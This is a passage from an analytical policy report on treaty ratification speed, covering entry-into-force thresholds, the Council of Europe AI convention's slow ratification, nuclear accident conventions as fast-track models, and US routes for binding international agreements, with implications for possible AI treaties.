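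### When states copy or wait for one another

The least realistic assumption is that states decide independently, since they often copy each other. In the *Web Appendix*, the odds that a country would ratify a treaty were about 2 per cent higher for each additional country that had ratified it, and about 3 per cent higher for each additional percentage point of the country's own region that had done so. The general popularity of some treaties could explain some of this, but the pattern largely held when the researchers compared countries within the same treaty. *Drivers of ratification rates in global biodiversity governance* reports a similar effect for the UN's biodiversity convention, though only among regional neighbours.

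Ratifications come in clusters because states copy one another. A treaty may gain few members for years and then many in a few months, so the formula's estimate can be far too high or far too low. Governments can also agree to deposit their instruments on the same day, as six apparently did for the IAEA.

States may also hold back because others are joining. If enough countries cut pollution, a country that stays out of the treaty gets cleaner air without paying for it, which economists call free-riding. Nazarova explains the difference using economist Ulrich Wagner's work on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Wagner found that each ratification made the next more attractive, so copying was stronger than free-riding in that case.

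A state that ratifies a security treaty also risks being bound while a rival is not. If all 44 listed states must ratify and two of them each refuse to go first, the treaty will never take effect, whereas the expected wait would otherwise be 22 years.

A high threshold for entry into force can reassure a government, because its treaty obligations will not begin until the others have accepted them too. In a student paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) argues that states choose demanding thresholds to protect themselves from free-riders. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties in Diallo's sample required ratification by particular states or groups, which fits the argument, since a country gains little by free-riding on other countries' respect for human rights. Lowering the threshold of an AI treaty could therefore delay its entry into force if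 it made governments slower to ratify, even though fewer ratifications would be needed.

### Four treaties and their thresholds

| Treaty | Adopted | Entry threshold | Entered into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | 55 parties with 55% of emissions | November 2016 | 11 months |
| High seas biodiversity agreement | June 2023 | 60 parties | January 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
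| Law of the Sea Convention | April 1982 | 60 parties | November 1994 | 12 years 6 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force | 30 years so far |

The Law of the Sea Convention and the high seas agreement both needed 60 ratifications, but the Convention took almost five times as long to get them. Solving the formula for the yearly ratification rate gives an estimate of how willing governments were to join. If about 170 states could have joined the Convention and 195 the high seas agreement, the time from opening for signature to the sixtieth ratification implies yearly rates of roughly 0.04 for the Convention and 0.18 for the agreement.

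Money explains much of the difference. The Law of the Sea Convention's original rules on deep-sea mining would have made companies share technology and pay an international authority. Ronald Reagan refused to sign it, and most other industrial countries stayed out. Nearly all of the first 60 ratifications came from developing countries. The 60th, from Guyana in November 1993, meant that the convention would take effect 12 months later. By then governments had agreed to rewrite the mining rules, partly because they did not want the treaty to start without the main industrial powers. Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined between 1994 and 1997, but the United States never has.

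The high seas agreement lets its members create protected areas in waters that belong to no country. It builds on the Law of the Sea Convention, and members will choose the protected areas later, so ratifying placed few immediate burdens on governments. Campaigners also had a deadline, the UN Ocean Conference in Nice in June 2025, where more than a dozen states ratified. Morocco's ratification that September was the sixtieth, and the agreement entered into force 120 days later. Negotiating the agreement took longer than ratifying it, with UN discussions beginning almost twenty years before states adopted the text.

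The Paris Agreement's threshold looked harder to meet, because its 55 parties had to account for 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. But it did not require any particular country to join, so no single government could block it. China and the United States, with about 38 per cent of emissions between them, joined on the same day, 3 September 2016. The European Union followed on 5 October, without waiting for all its members to finish their own procedures, and the agreement took effect 30 days later.

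The Paris Agreement was easy to accept because each country sets its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it. This allowed Barack Obama to join without asking the Senate, where he would almost certainly have lost. Joining without Senate approval also made the agreement easy to leave. The United States withdrew in November 2020, rejoined the following February and left again in January 2026.

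The earlier Kyoto Protocol had a similar threshold but demanded more, setting binding targets for developed countries. To enter into force, it needed ratification by developed countries that accounted for 55 per cent of the developed world's emissions in 1990. The United States, which produced 36 per cent of these, refused to ratify, so the protocol could not start without Russia, which produced 17 per cent. A state whose ratification is essential can demand concessions in return, and according to Mazzega, Russia reportedly ratified in exchange for acceptance into the World Trade Organization. The protocol entered into force in 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

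Under the test-ban treaty, any one of 44 states can block entry into force by not ratifying. The drafters listed the countries that had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, to include every country that might build a bomb. India announced in June 1996, before the text was final, that it would not sign. From then on, the treaty could not enter into force unless India changed its mind, no matter how quickly the others ratified.

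Domestic politics kept the United States from ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Bill Clinton signed it the day it opened for signature, but as Haftel and Thompson note, he could not get the 67 votes he needed in a Republican-controlled Senate. In October 1999 only 48 senators voted in favour. Other governments then had less reason to hurry. China has signed but not ratified, and Pakistan has long tied its signature to India's.

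In February 2012, Indonesia became the thirty-sixth of the 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can enter into force. None of the others has ratified since, and in November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, citing the American failure to ratify. The nine states that still need to ratify are the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, and its monitoring system already works. If it had needed only 60 ratifications, as the Law of the Sea Convention did, it would have been in force by the end of 2001, but without the United States, China, India or Pakistan.

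## The first AI treaty and the pace of AI since it opened for signature

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications to enter into force, while the test-ban treaty needs 44. The AI convention had one ratification by late October 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature.

### From the first committee to the first ratification

Work began in 2019, when the Council of Europe asked a committee whether such a treaty was feasible, according to the organisation's overview. The committee set out possible elements in December 2021. A second committee wrote the text between June 2022 and March 2024, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025). All 46 member states took part, as did the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The members' governments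 adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and gained ten signatories that day, including the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. Others followed slowly. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still showed 21 signatories on 23 October, and only the EU had ratified.

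Some websites have published false reports about the convention's status. For example, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) incorrectly stated in an August 2025 update that the United Kingdom, France, Norway and others had ratified the convention and that it would enter into force that November. France could not have ratified it on its own, because the EU joins on behalf of its members.

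The EU took 20 months to ratify even though it had to change very little of its own law. Its AI Act, which covers most of the same ground, had entered into force five weeks before the signing. The European Parliament could not vote until the Commission proposed ratification, which took nine months. Parliament gave its consent nine months later, in March 2026, and the EU ratified that May.

Governments drafted the convention in 21 months, but 29 months later, in October 2026, it had still not entered into force. The IAEA's founders, by contrast, spent nearly all of their time reaching agreement. The contrast is weaker if the count for the convention starts with the 2019 feasibility study, because reaching agreement then took about five years.

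A wait of 29 months is not unusual. The environmental treaties that Mazzega studied took a median of 4.4 years to enter into force. In March 2026, the Berlin think tank GPPi (2026) thought this convention would probably get its five ratifications. But under the final clauses, it would take effect only on the first day of the month after a three-month wait from the fifth ratification. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would start on 1 April 2027. Parties have two years from joining to submit their first reports, so the first evidence of what they have done might not arrive until 2029.

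### Why the other signatories have waited

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the delay, draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". The convention has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can already say it supports the first binding AI treaty. Ratifying adds little to that credit, but it helps to start the Conference of the Parties, where members will interpret the convention and track how each applies it. Governments may be wary of this forum because it could narrow their choices while competitors stay outside.

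This motive is plausible, though Portfolio only suggests it and quotes no government that gave it. Ordinary administrative work could also explain much of the delay. Each party must have an independent body to oversee compliance, and Hersey (2024) reported a month before the signing that no state had yet submitted plans for one. North Macedonia signed in May 2026 and still had to analyse the convention and align its national law with it, according to the news site Meta.mk. Switzerland signed in March 2025, and nineteen months later its government was still preparing binding measures and planning a survey of where public authorities use AI, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026).

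### Who counts towards the threshold, and who has to wait

At least three of the five ratifications must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts toward the five but not toward the three, because it is not a member state. Its 27 countries cannot count toward the three either, because the Council of the EU decided that only the Union should become a party, given how heavily the convention overlaps with EU law. That leaves 19 eligible member states, 15 of which have signed.

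ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* describes the convention's threshold for entry into force, five ratifications, as relatively low. It is very low in one respect, since Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, none of which has a large AI industry, could meet it together with the EU. But the pool of possible members is small. If each state ratified at the 2 per cent yearly rate typical of environmental treaties, five ratifications from 21 states would take 13 years on average.

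The EU's approach could also cause problems after the convention takes effect. The Council of the EU wants the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. With four other parties, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes. The Conference must adopt its rules by consensus, so any of the four could block this arrangement. In that case, the Commission should propose letting member states join alongside the EU, which could require up to 27 more national procedures.

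China, India and South Korea did not take part in the drafting, and they cannot join yet. Under the convention's text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), such states may accede only after the convention enters into force, and only by an invitation that every existing party agrees to. According to a note from the treaty office of the Council of Europe (2025), the state normally writes to ask for an invitation. The secretariat then consults all 46 members, including those that have not ratified, along with any parties from outside the organisation. A legal working group and the Committee of Ministers examine the request. An invitation lapses after five years, and a state that has deposited its instrument waits at least another three months.

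The delay among the signatories therefore keeps other countries out as well, and each of the first five parties will have a veto over China's membership. Such a veto may be deliberate in a treaty on human rights, since the organisation invited non-European states that shared its values, but it would be a serious weakness in an agreement on the most powerful AI systems.

### What the convention leaves out

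The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must seek to ensure, for example, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and can challenge decisions that rely heavily on AI. They must also assess risks and consider whether to ban certain uses. The convention does not limit computing power or provide for international inspectors.

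These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report. Norway and the EU chose the obligations, and Ukraine chose other measures. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. Every party must still address the risks from private companies, so "exemption" is a little strong, but in practice a government could rely largely on promises from its industry.

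The convention also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore usually not apply to a company training its most capable model until the company made the model available. Lawyers could argue that a sufficiently dangerous test falls under the exception, but the drafters did not write the convention for that purpose.

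The European Parliament's summary of its vote in March 2026 gave most space to protecting children from manipulative chatbots. In November its members called for another international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies that affect global security, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

Leaving out national security made the convention easier to ratify. The EU could act alone because the text stays within the area that the AI Act already covers, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. A treaty that let inspectors examine military AI or secret models would probably need approval from each EU government, and so would probably take longer than the EU's 20 months.

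The convention's general wording also keeps it relevant despite slow ratification. A duty to let people challenge an automated decision makes as much sense in 2026 as in 2024. Much of what people want from a treaty on advanced AI is more specific and more likely to go out of date.

### How far AI moved in the meantime

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 per cent in May 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to the test organisers' results, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

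The organisers had released a harder test by then, in which the solver explores unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

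| Date | The convention | AI on the ARC tests |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2025 | The Commission proposes that the EU ratify | ARC-AGI-2: 3% |
| March 2026 | The European Parliament consents | ARC-AGI-3: under 1% |
| October and November 2026 | One ratification, as of 23 October | ARC-AGI-2: 95.8%; ARC-AGI-3: 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The organisers design these tests to be hard for current models, so a low starting score is expected. A high score on puzzles is also weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Still, if negotiators in March 2026 had drafted stricter rules for any model that could pass ARC-AGI-3, no such model would have existed at the time, but one would have existed before most parliaments had seen the text.

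Progress may also be speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speedup. At that pace, the models would improve as much on these tasks during a 20-month ratification as they previously did in 40 months. The estimate concerns one company and one kind of task, and outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

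The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that pace continued into the autumn, the computing power sold each quarter grew about sevenfold between September 2024, when the convention opened for signature, and October 2026.

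### How delay would weaken a limit on computing power

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and models trained with more calculations have generally been more capable. The largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. Both facts make computing power attractive to limit by treaty.

Imagine a treaty that forbids anyone to train a model with more than *L* calculations unless inspectors approve. Its drafters set *L* just below the point at which they think models become dangerous. But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer calculations. If the number needed halves every *h* years, then after *t* years a model trained exactly at the limit is as capable as one that would originally have needed

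**L × 2^(t/h)**

calculations. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the number halves every year. It sets this beside the growth in chip sales at Epoch AI's rate.

| Time from adoption to entry into force | Original computing equivalent of a model at the limit | Growth in quarterly chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months (IAEA Statute) | 1.7 × L | 2 times |
| 29 months (AI convention so far) | 5 × L | 9 times |
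| 4.4 years (median environmental treaty) | 21 × L | 58 times |

The last row is the least reliable because growth in chip sales has already slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, and may slow further.

The limit becomes too loose for the best developers, who can build a dangerous model without reaching it. It may also become too strict for everyone else, because companies well behind the leaders can now afford to cross it with models that nobody considers dangerous. Inspectors would spend more of their time on those companies, unless the same few buyers took all the extra chips. Drafters could set the limit lower from the start so that it doesn't become too loose, but it would then restrict harmless models in the early years and attract more opposition. They could also include a procedure for updating the limit, though it would normally work only once the treaty was in force.

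A limit on training also doesn't cover other uses of the same chips, such as letting a finished model reason for longer or running thousands of copies together. If these became the main route to dangerous abilities while parliaments were still debating the treaty, the limit would be accurate for training but would not address the main source of risk.

The relevant developers change as well. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, after drafting of the AI convention began in June 2022. A treaty that named companies at that point would have left them out. Naming countries is safer, but that list can also go out of date if a new country builds large data centres. Under a threshold like the test-ban treaty's, drafters would have to guess years ahead which countries would matter.

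Checking compliance could also become harder. If the treaty requires chipmakers to fit each new AI chip with a device that lets inspectors trace it, chips sold before the rule starts would lack one. When sales double every nine months, so does the total computing power ever sold, so each nine months of delay doubles the amount that inspectors cannot trace. If training also needs fewer calculations each year, the same stock of untraceable chips can produce a more capable model, perhaps in a building that nobody would notice.

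The same growth helps inspectors once the treaty starts. Traceable chips would make up about half of the world's AI computing power after nine months and almost nine-tenths after 29 months, so inspectors would then be able to see most AI computing. That is reassuring if the danger comes only from the very largest training runs, which need the newest chips. If older chips are enough to train a dangerous model, though, the remaining share is still a concern, because a small share of a huge total can be a lot of computing power.

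### The view that AI's effects arrive slowly

Rapid progress in AI does not by itself show that ordinary ratification is too slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The ARC tests and METR's well-specified tasks have checkable answers, so they may be a poor guide to how soon AI can replace, say, a social worker.

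Before a welfare office can let an AI system decide who receives benefits, for example, it has to buy the system, connect its records, train its staff and work out how people will appeal. A better model may come out every few months, but the office does not reorganise that often. This leaves time for laws, and often for treaties, between the invention of a system and its widespread use. Switzerland's plan to survey its authorities' use of AI makes sense only if that use changes slowly enough for the survey to remain useful.

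If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, the ordinary pace of ratification should be tolerable for risks that grow as organisations adopt AI. These include discrimination in hiring and policing, official decisions that nobody can explain, and the gradual loss of privacy or jobs. They are largely the risks that the Council of Europe's convention addresses. A delay of two or three years still does harm, because people treated unfairly by an AI system in the meantime cannot rely on the treaty. But national law may protect them, and governments can correct many of the mistakes later.

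The argument is much less reassuring where a single organisation can cause the damage. A criminal group can use AI to attack hospitals' computers even if the hospitals have not adopted AI. A company could lose control of a model inside its own data centre, or use AI to speed up its own research, without any change in the wider economy. METR's assessment concerns this last possibility. Kapoor and his colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the gains from automated research are modest, governments will have longer to act, but they would not know this in advance.

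Attackers face practical obstacles too. Someone who gets AI instructions for making a dangerous virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Kapoor and his colleagues regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence, and governments can improve much of it without a treaty. But resilience also depends on organisations changing, and the slowness that protects people from some of AI's effects would leave them exposed to others. For example, thousands of hospitals have to update their software, and an attacker needs to find only one that has not.

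Military AI falls between these cases. Armed forces usually buy and adopt equipment slowly, which gives diplomats time, but a war can shorten the process to months. Because parliamentary time is limited, governments could leave rules on hiring software to ordinary ratification and look for faster ways to join agreements on dangers that a single developer, attacker or army could create.

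## Agreements that bind on signature or with few members

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose it. A treaty requiring states to report such accidents entered into force on 27 October 1986, six months after the explosion. A companion treaty on emergency help followed on 26 February 1987. Both treaties let a state bind itself by signature alone and needed only three states to enter into force. Those could be any three states, and any other state could join later without the members' permission.

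### From accident to treaty in six months

The IAEA's Board of Governors decided on 21 May 1986 to have the two treaties drafted. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September, and 50 states signed that day, as the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported.

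The experts based the notification convention on voluntary guidelines for reporting accidents, which the IAEA had published in 1984 and Soviet officials had helped to draft. Negotiators also put off the hardest questions. Several governments wanted the convention to cover nuclear weapons and smaller accidents, but the conference passed their proposals to the Board for later discussion. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

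Under Article 12 of the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state can consent to be bound by signature alone, by ratification after signature, or by accession. The convention was to enter into force 30 days after three states had consented. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway all signed on the day it opened for signature without making their signatures subject to ratification, so it entered into force on 27 October 1986.

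The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists when other states consented, and those dates can be used to estimate how much time each clause saved. The estimates in the table change one clause at a time and keep the real dates.

| Final clauses | Entry into force | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 27 October 1986 | None |
| Three states, but by ratification or accession only | 26 February 1987 | 4 months |
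| Any 18 states, the number the IAEA Statute needed | About the start of November 1987 | 12 months |
| The five recognised nuclear-weapon states must all join | 12 March 1990 | 3 years 4 months |

Governments might have acted differently under other rules. Denmark was ready to be bound on the first day, so it could perhaps have ratified within weeks if required, and definitive signature may have saved less than four months. The last row is more reliable, because Britain could have ratified sooner but did not until February 1990. Avoiding a list of required states probably saved far more time than letting states bind themselves by signature.

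### Binding by signature

Definitive signature removes the period between signing and ratifying, so a government that needs approval at home, such as from its parliament, has to get it before signing. The Chernobyl drafters made this a little easier, perhaps by accident, by settling the wording six weeks before the signing, which gave governments time to check the text against their own law. Drafters of an AI agreement could deliberately allow time for this by publishing the final text several months before it opens for signature.

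This gives a parliament less time and means it votes before other countries have shown whether they will join. If a government signs definitively without consulting parliament, parliament loses any real choice about joining.

Definitive signature is rare in modern multilateral treaties and common in bilateral ones, according to the United Nations handbook on final clauses. The handbook's examples include a 1997 agreement on vehicle inspections and the 1998 Tampere Convention on telecommunications for disaster relief. These are technical or humanitarian subjects on which a minister may already have enough authority to bind the state. Of about 70 states that signed the notification convention, only four bound themselves by signature alone, the last of them Malaysia, in September 1987.

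A state is unlikely to bind itself by mistake when it signs. The UN Secretary-General, when acting as depositary, treats a signature as subject to ratification unless the signatory has confirmed in writing that it is final.

Definitive signature is still useful as an option, because a few quick states can bring a treaty into force and others can join later. The Nordic countries did this with a 1963 agreement to help one another after radiation accidents. Sweden signed definitively in October 1963, and the agreement took effect when Norway ratified it in June 1964, according to the IAEA's *Nordic Mutual Emergency Assistance Agreement in Connection with Radiation Accidents* (1966). Sweden and Norway did not have to wait for Denmark, which ratified that August, or Finland, which ratified the following June.

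### Starting with any three states

A low entry threshold lets a treaty take effect after fewer countries have joined, but it does not make any country ratify faster. The notification convention bound the Soviet Union from January 1987, China from October 1987, the United States from October 1988, France from April 1989 and Britain from March 1990. For the first ten weeks it was in force, Czechoslovakia was the only member with nuclear power stations. If an American reactor had sent radiation into Canada in 1987, the United States would have had no duty under the convention to report it, even though it was in force.

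Starting the notification convention with few members did little harm because early members gave up almost nothing by joining first. A member must warn every state that radiation from an accident may reach, including non-members, and the IAEA passes the warning to all its own members. States can therefore benefit without joining, but sending a warning takes little effort. Most countries with nuclear power stations also said they would follow the convention voluntarily until it took effect.

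A low membership threshold suits duties worth accepting even if other states do not, such as reporting a serious AI incident or naming an official whom other governments can call at any hour. A limit on AI training would be much harder to start this way, because governments might refuse to join until their rivals did, even if the treaty legally needed only three members.

A treaty that does not list required states avoids the deadlock that has stopped the test-ban treaty, but it can take effect without the countries that matter most. A notification treaty was worth having even among only Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway, but an AI training limit among three small countries would bind almost none of the companies able to train the largest models.

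Drafters can set different conditions for when each duty takes effect. For example, information sharing could begin once any three states had joined, while the limit on training could begin once several of the countries with the most computing power had joined. If those countries were slow to join, only the training limit would be delayed.

### Letting any state join

Any state can accede to the notification convention without a vote or an invitation. New Zealand, which had not signed, joined in March 1987, less than six months after the convention opened. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, including four international organisations, and nearly half of the parties joined by accession. States that did not help draft the Council of Europe's AI convention need an invitation to join it, and every party must support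 that invitation.

Open accession also means that one member cannot keep out an enemy. Iraq ratified the notification convention in 1988 but stated that this did not imply recognition of Israel. Israel objected to the statement and ratified the following year. As parties, each could owe the other a warning. If accession had needed unanimous approval, either might have tried to exclude the other.

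The disadvantage is that members cannot choose whom they deal with. This matters little for radiation readings, which every affected country needs, but more for details of how to disable an AI model's safeguards, because a hostile government could join to collect them. An AI agreement could stay open to all states and restrict only the most sensitive information, much as the notification convention lets a government supply information in confidence. Members would need to agree on that restriction before the first new state joins, because a new member might object to it.

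### How little the notification convention requires

The speed also depended on how modest the obligations were. A state must report an accident "forthwith" only if radioactive material is escaping or likely to escape and may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The state itself makes that judgement first. It must then supply whatever relevant information it has, such as the likely cause, the weather forecast and monitoring results, but it is not subject to inspection.

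Members can refuse compulsory arbitration and the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, as China, France, India and the Soviet Union did. Members can also leave on one year's notice. A cautious government therefore risked little by joining.

Other governments objected that the convention covered too few accidents. Italy and Saudi Arabia wanted states to report every accident, including those confined to one country. India called the convention defective because it did not require reports of accidents involving nuclear weapons. India ratified it anyway in January 1988, citing public promises by the five nuclear-weapon states to report such accidents voluntarily.

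The convention also might not have helped in April 1986. Boris Shcherbina, the Soviet official who led the investigation, said the Soviet Union was late to disclose Chernobyl because it had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that radiation would cross the border. If so, it might have thought it had nothing to report. Asked about this, Blix pointed out that an obligation differs from a guideline. A legal duty at least gives officials a reason to find out quickly and makes silence harder to defend.

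An AI version would face a similar problem at an earlier stage. Governments usually license nuclear power stations and can require operators to report accidents, but a government may not know that an AI company has lost control of a model unless the company tells it. A treaty on AI incidents would therefore be of limited use in countries that do not require companies to report incidents to their own government.

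### Why the assistance convention took longer

The assistance convention opened for signature on the same day as the notification convention and has the same clauses on consent and entry into force. Yet it took five months to enter into force, while the notification convention took one. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1987), only Norway bound itself by signature on the first day. Czechoslovakia and Denmark also signed, but their signatures did not bind them. The Soviet Union ratified in December 1986, and its Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics both ratified on 26 January 1987, which brought the number of bound states past three.

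Ukraine and Byelorussia had their own seats at the United Nations but were under Soviet control, so in practice two governments, in Oslo and Moscow, brought a worldwide treaty into force. A required number of member states can be easy to reach without many independent governments joining. This weakness would matter more in a treaty with demanding obligations.

The most likely reason for the delay is that the second convention affected more national law, which a foreign minister usually cannot change by signing a document. The Los Angeles Times reported that many countries would need legislation for it. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as published by the Centre for International Law, requires a state that asks for help to give foreign emergency workers immunity from arrest and lawsuits, exempt them from taxes, and take responsibility for most claims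 arising from the help.

The drafters softened these duties as well. A state can opt out of many of the rules on immunity, tax and compensation when it joins. A state asked for help only has to decide promptly whether it can help and on what terms, and it may refuse. Even so, fewer governments were willing to bind themselves on the first day. The two conventions had identical final clauses but produced different results because their duties differed. An AI treaty that lets inspectors into private data centres would change national law much more than either convention did.

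### Three American routes

The United States signed the notification convention on the day it opened for signature but treated it as needing Senate approval. It ratified almost two years later, in September 1988, although the duties were light and hardly anyone opposed reporting nuclear accidents. American presidents can bind the country more quickly through executive agreements, depending on the legal authority for the agreement.

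| Route | Vote needed | Usual speed | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Often one or more years, sometimes decades | Presidents have generally acted alone in modern practice |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, before or after the deal | About a year for a large trade deal; can bind on signature if Congress has approved in advance | Lawyers dispute whether a president can act alone |
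| Sole executive agreement | None | Can bind on signature | A later president can generally leave without Congress |

The Law of the Sea Convention shows how slow the constitutional route can be. It has been before the Senate since 1994, and had already waited more than a decade when Hathaway (2008) noted the delay.

A congressional-executive agreement avoids the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), signed in December 1992, took effect in January 1994 after Congress approved it by ordinary legislation. The Senate vote was 61 to 38, short of the two-thirds a treaty would have needed. A bill can still need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, unless Congress has set up a special procedure, as it had for NAFTA.

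Congress can also approve agreements in advance. A 2018 law, for example, authorises agreements with certain foreign governments on access to electronic data. This is potentially the fastest route with a clear legal basis, because Congress sets the terms first and the president can then sign a binding agreement within them. But Congress must trust the president before seeing the final text.

The United States makes most of its international agreements as executive agreements, which do not go through the Senate's treaty procedure. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a report for Congress, cites estimates that executive agreements make up more than 90 per cent of the country's international agreements. Slides published by the Midcoast Forum count 388 treaties and 6,172 executive agreements between 1989 and 2016, which puts the share at 94 per cent. Hathaway, Bradley and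 Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, write that new constitutional treaties have nearly stopped, while the country continues to make hundreds of other binding agreements.

Presidents usually rely on Congress for the authority to make executive agreements. A study of agreements from 1946 to 1972, cited in Chan Robles' *International Agreements Without Senate Approval*, found that 88.3 per cent rested at least partly on a statute and 6.2 per cent on an earlier treaty. Only 5.5 per cent rested solely on the president's own powers. The figures are old and count a minor postal arrangement the same as a peace agreement, but they give little support for a president restricting a major industry alone.

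The quick routes can also leave Congress poorly informed. Presidents must report agreements to it, but a government auditor reviewed 311 agreements and important non-binding arrangements reported between October 2023 and March 2025 and found that nearly a third were reported late. Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, argues that even timely reporting is no substitute for consent. She suggests that Congress automatically block funding for agreements reported late unless it votes to release the money. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by requiring publication before it takes effect, though that would delay it slightly.

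### How long an American promise lasts

Other countries care about whether the United States will stay in an agreement as well as how fast it can join. Bradley (2017) told a Senate committee that people in the nineteenth century generally assumed a president needed to work with Congress to end an agreement, but that later presidents have generally acted alone. The two-thirds vote that makes a treaty hard to enter therefore does not necessarily make it hard to leave.

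Researchers disagree about which kind of agreement produces the more lasting commitment. Julian Nyarko found that constitutional treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements, even after allowing for differences such as which president made them, and he takes this as a sign of stronger commitment. Koremenos (2019) questions whether how long an agreement lasts is a good measure of commitment. Governments may choose treaties for matters they already expect to be stable, and an agreement may end because it has achieved its purpose. Hathaway argues that congressional-executive agreements are more reliable, partly because a president would find it harder to withdraw from them unilaterally.

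The text of an agreement can help by delaying withdrawal, whichever route a president uses. Under the notification convention, for example, a president who wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, and the country's duties would continue until the year ended. A notice period gives other countries time to respond, but a year is a long time in AI, and some governments might be less willing to join if they could not leave quickly in an emergency.

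### Could a president bind AI companies alone?

Supporters of a broad presidential power have a good precedent in the 1981 agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis, which Jimmy Carter made without a vote in Congress. The agreement stopped American companies from pursuing many claims against Iran in American courts and sent them to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, so a president's agreement can sometimes restrict what private companies do.

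But the Court relied on a practice, accepted by Congress, of presidents settling claims with foreign governments for generations. In 2008 it suggested that this reasoning applies only in narrow circumstances backed by an especially long practice. Presidents have no such history of limiting the size of computer programs or letting foreign inspectors into private data centres.

Mulligan also describes a different argument, made by some lawyers, that the president can conclude an agreement without separate permission if it can be carried out entirely under existing law and Congress has not objected. Barack Obama's administration made arguments of this kind for agreements on climate change, mercury and counterfeit goods. Critics answer that permission to regulate at home is different from permission to make a binding promise abroad, which must come from the Constitution, an approved treaty or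 an act of Congress. No court has settled the matter.

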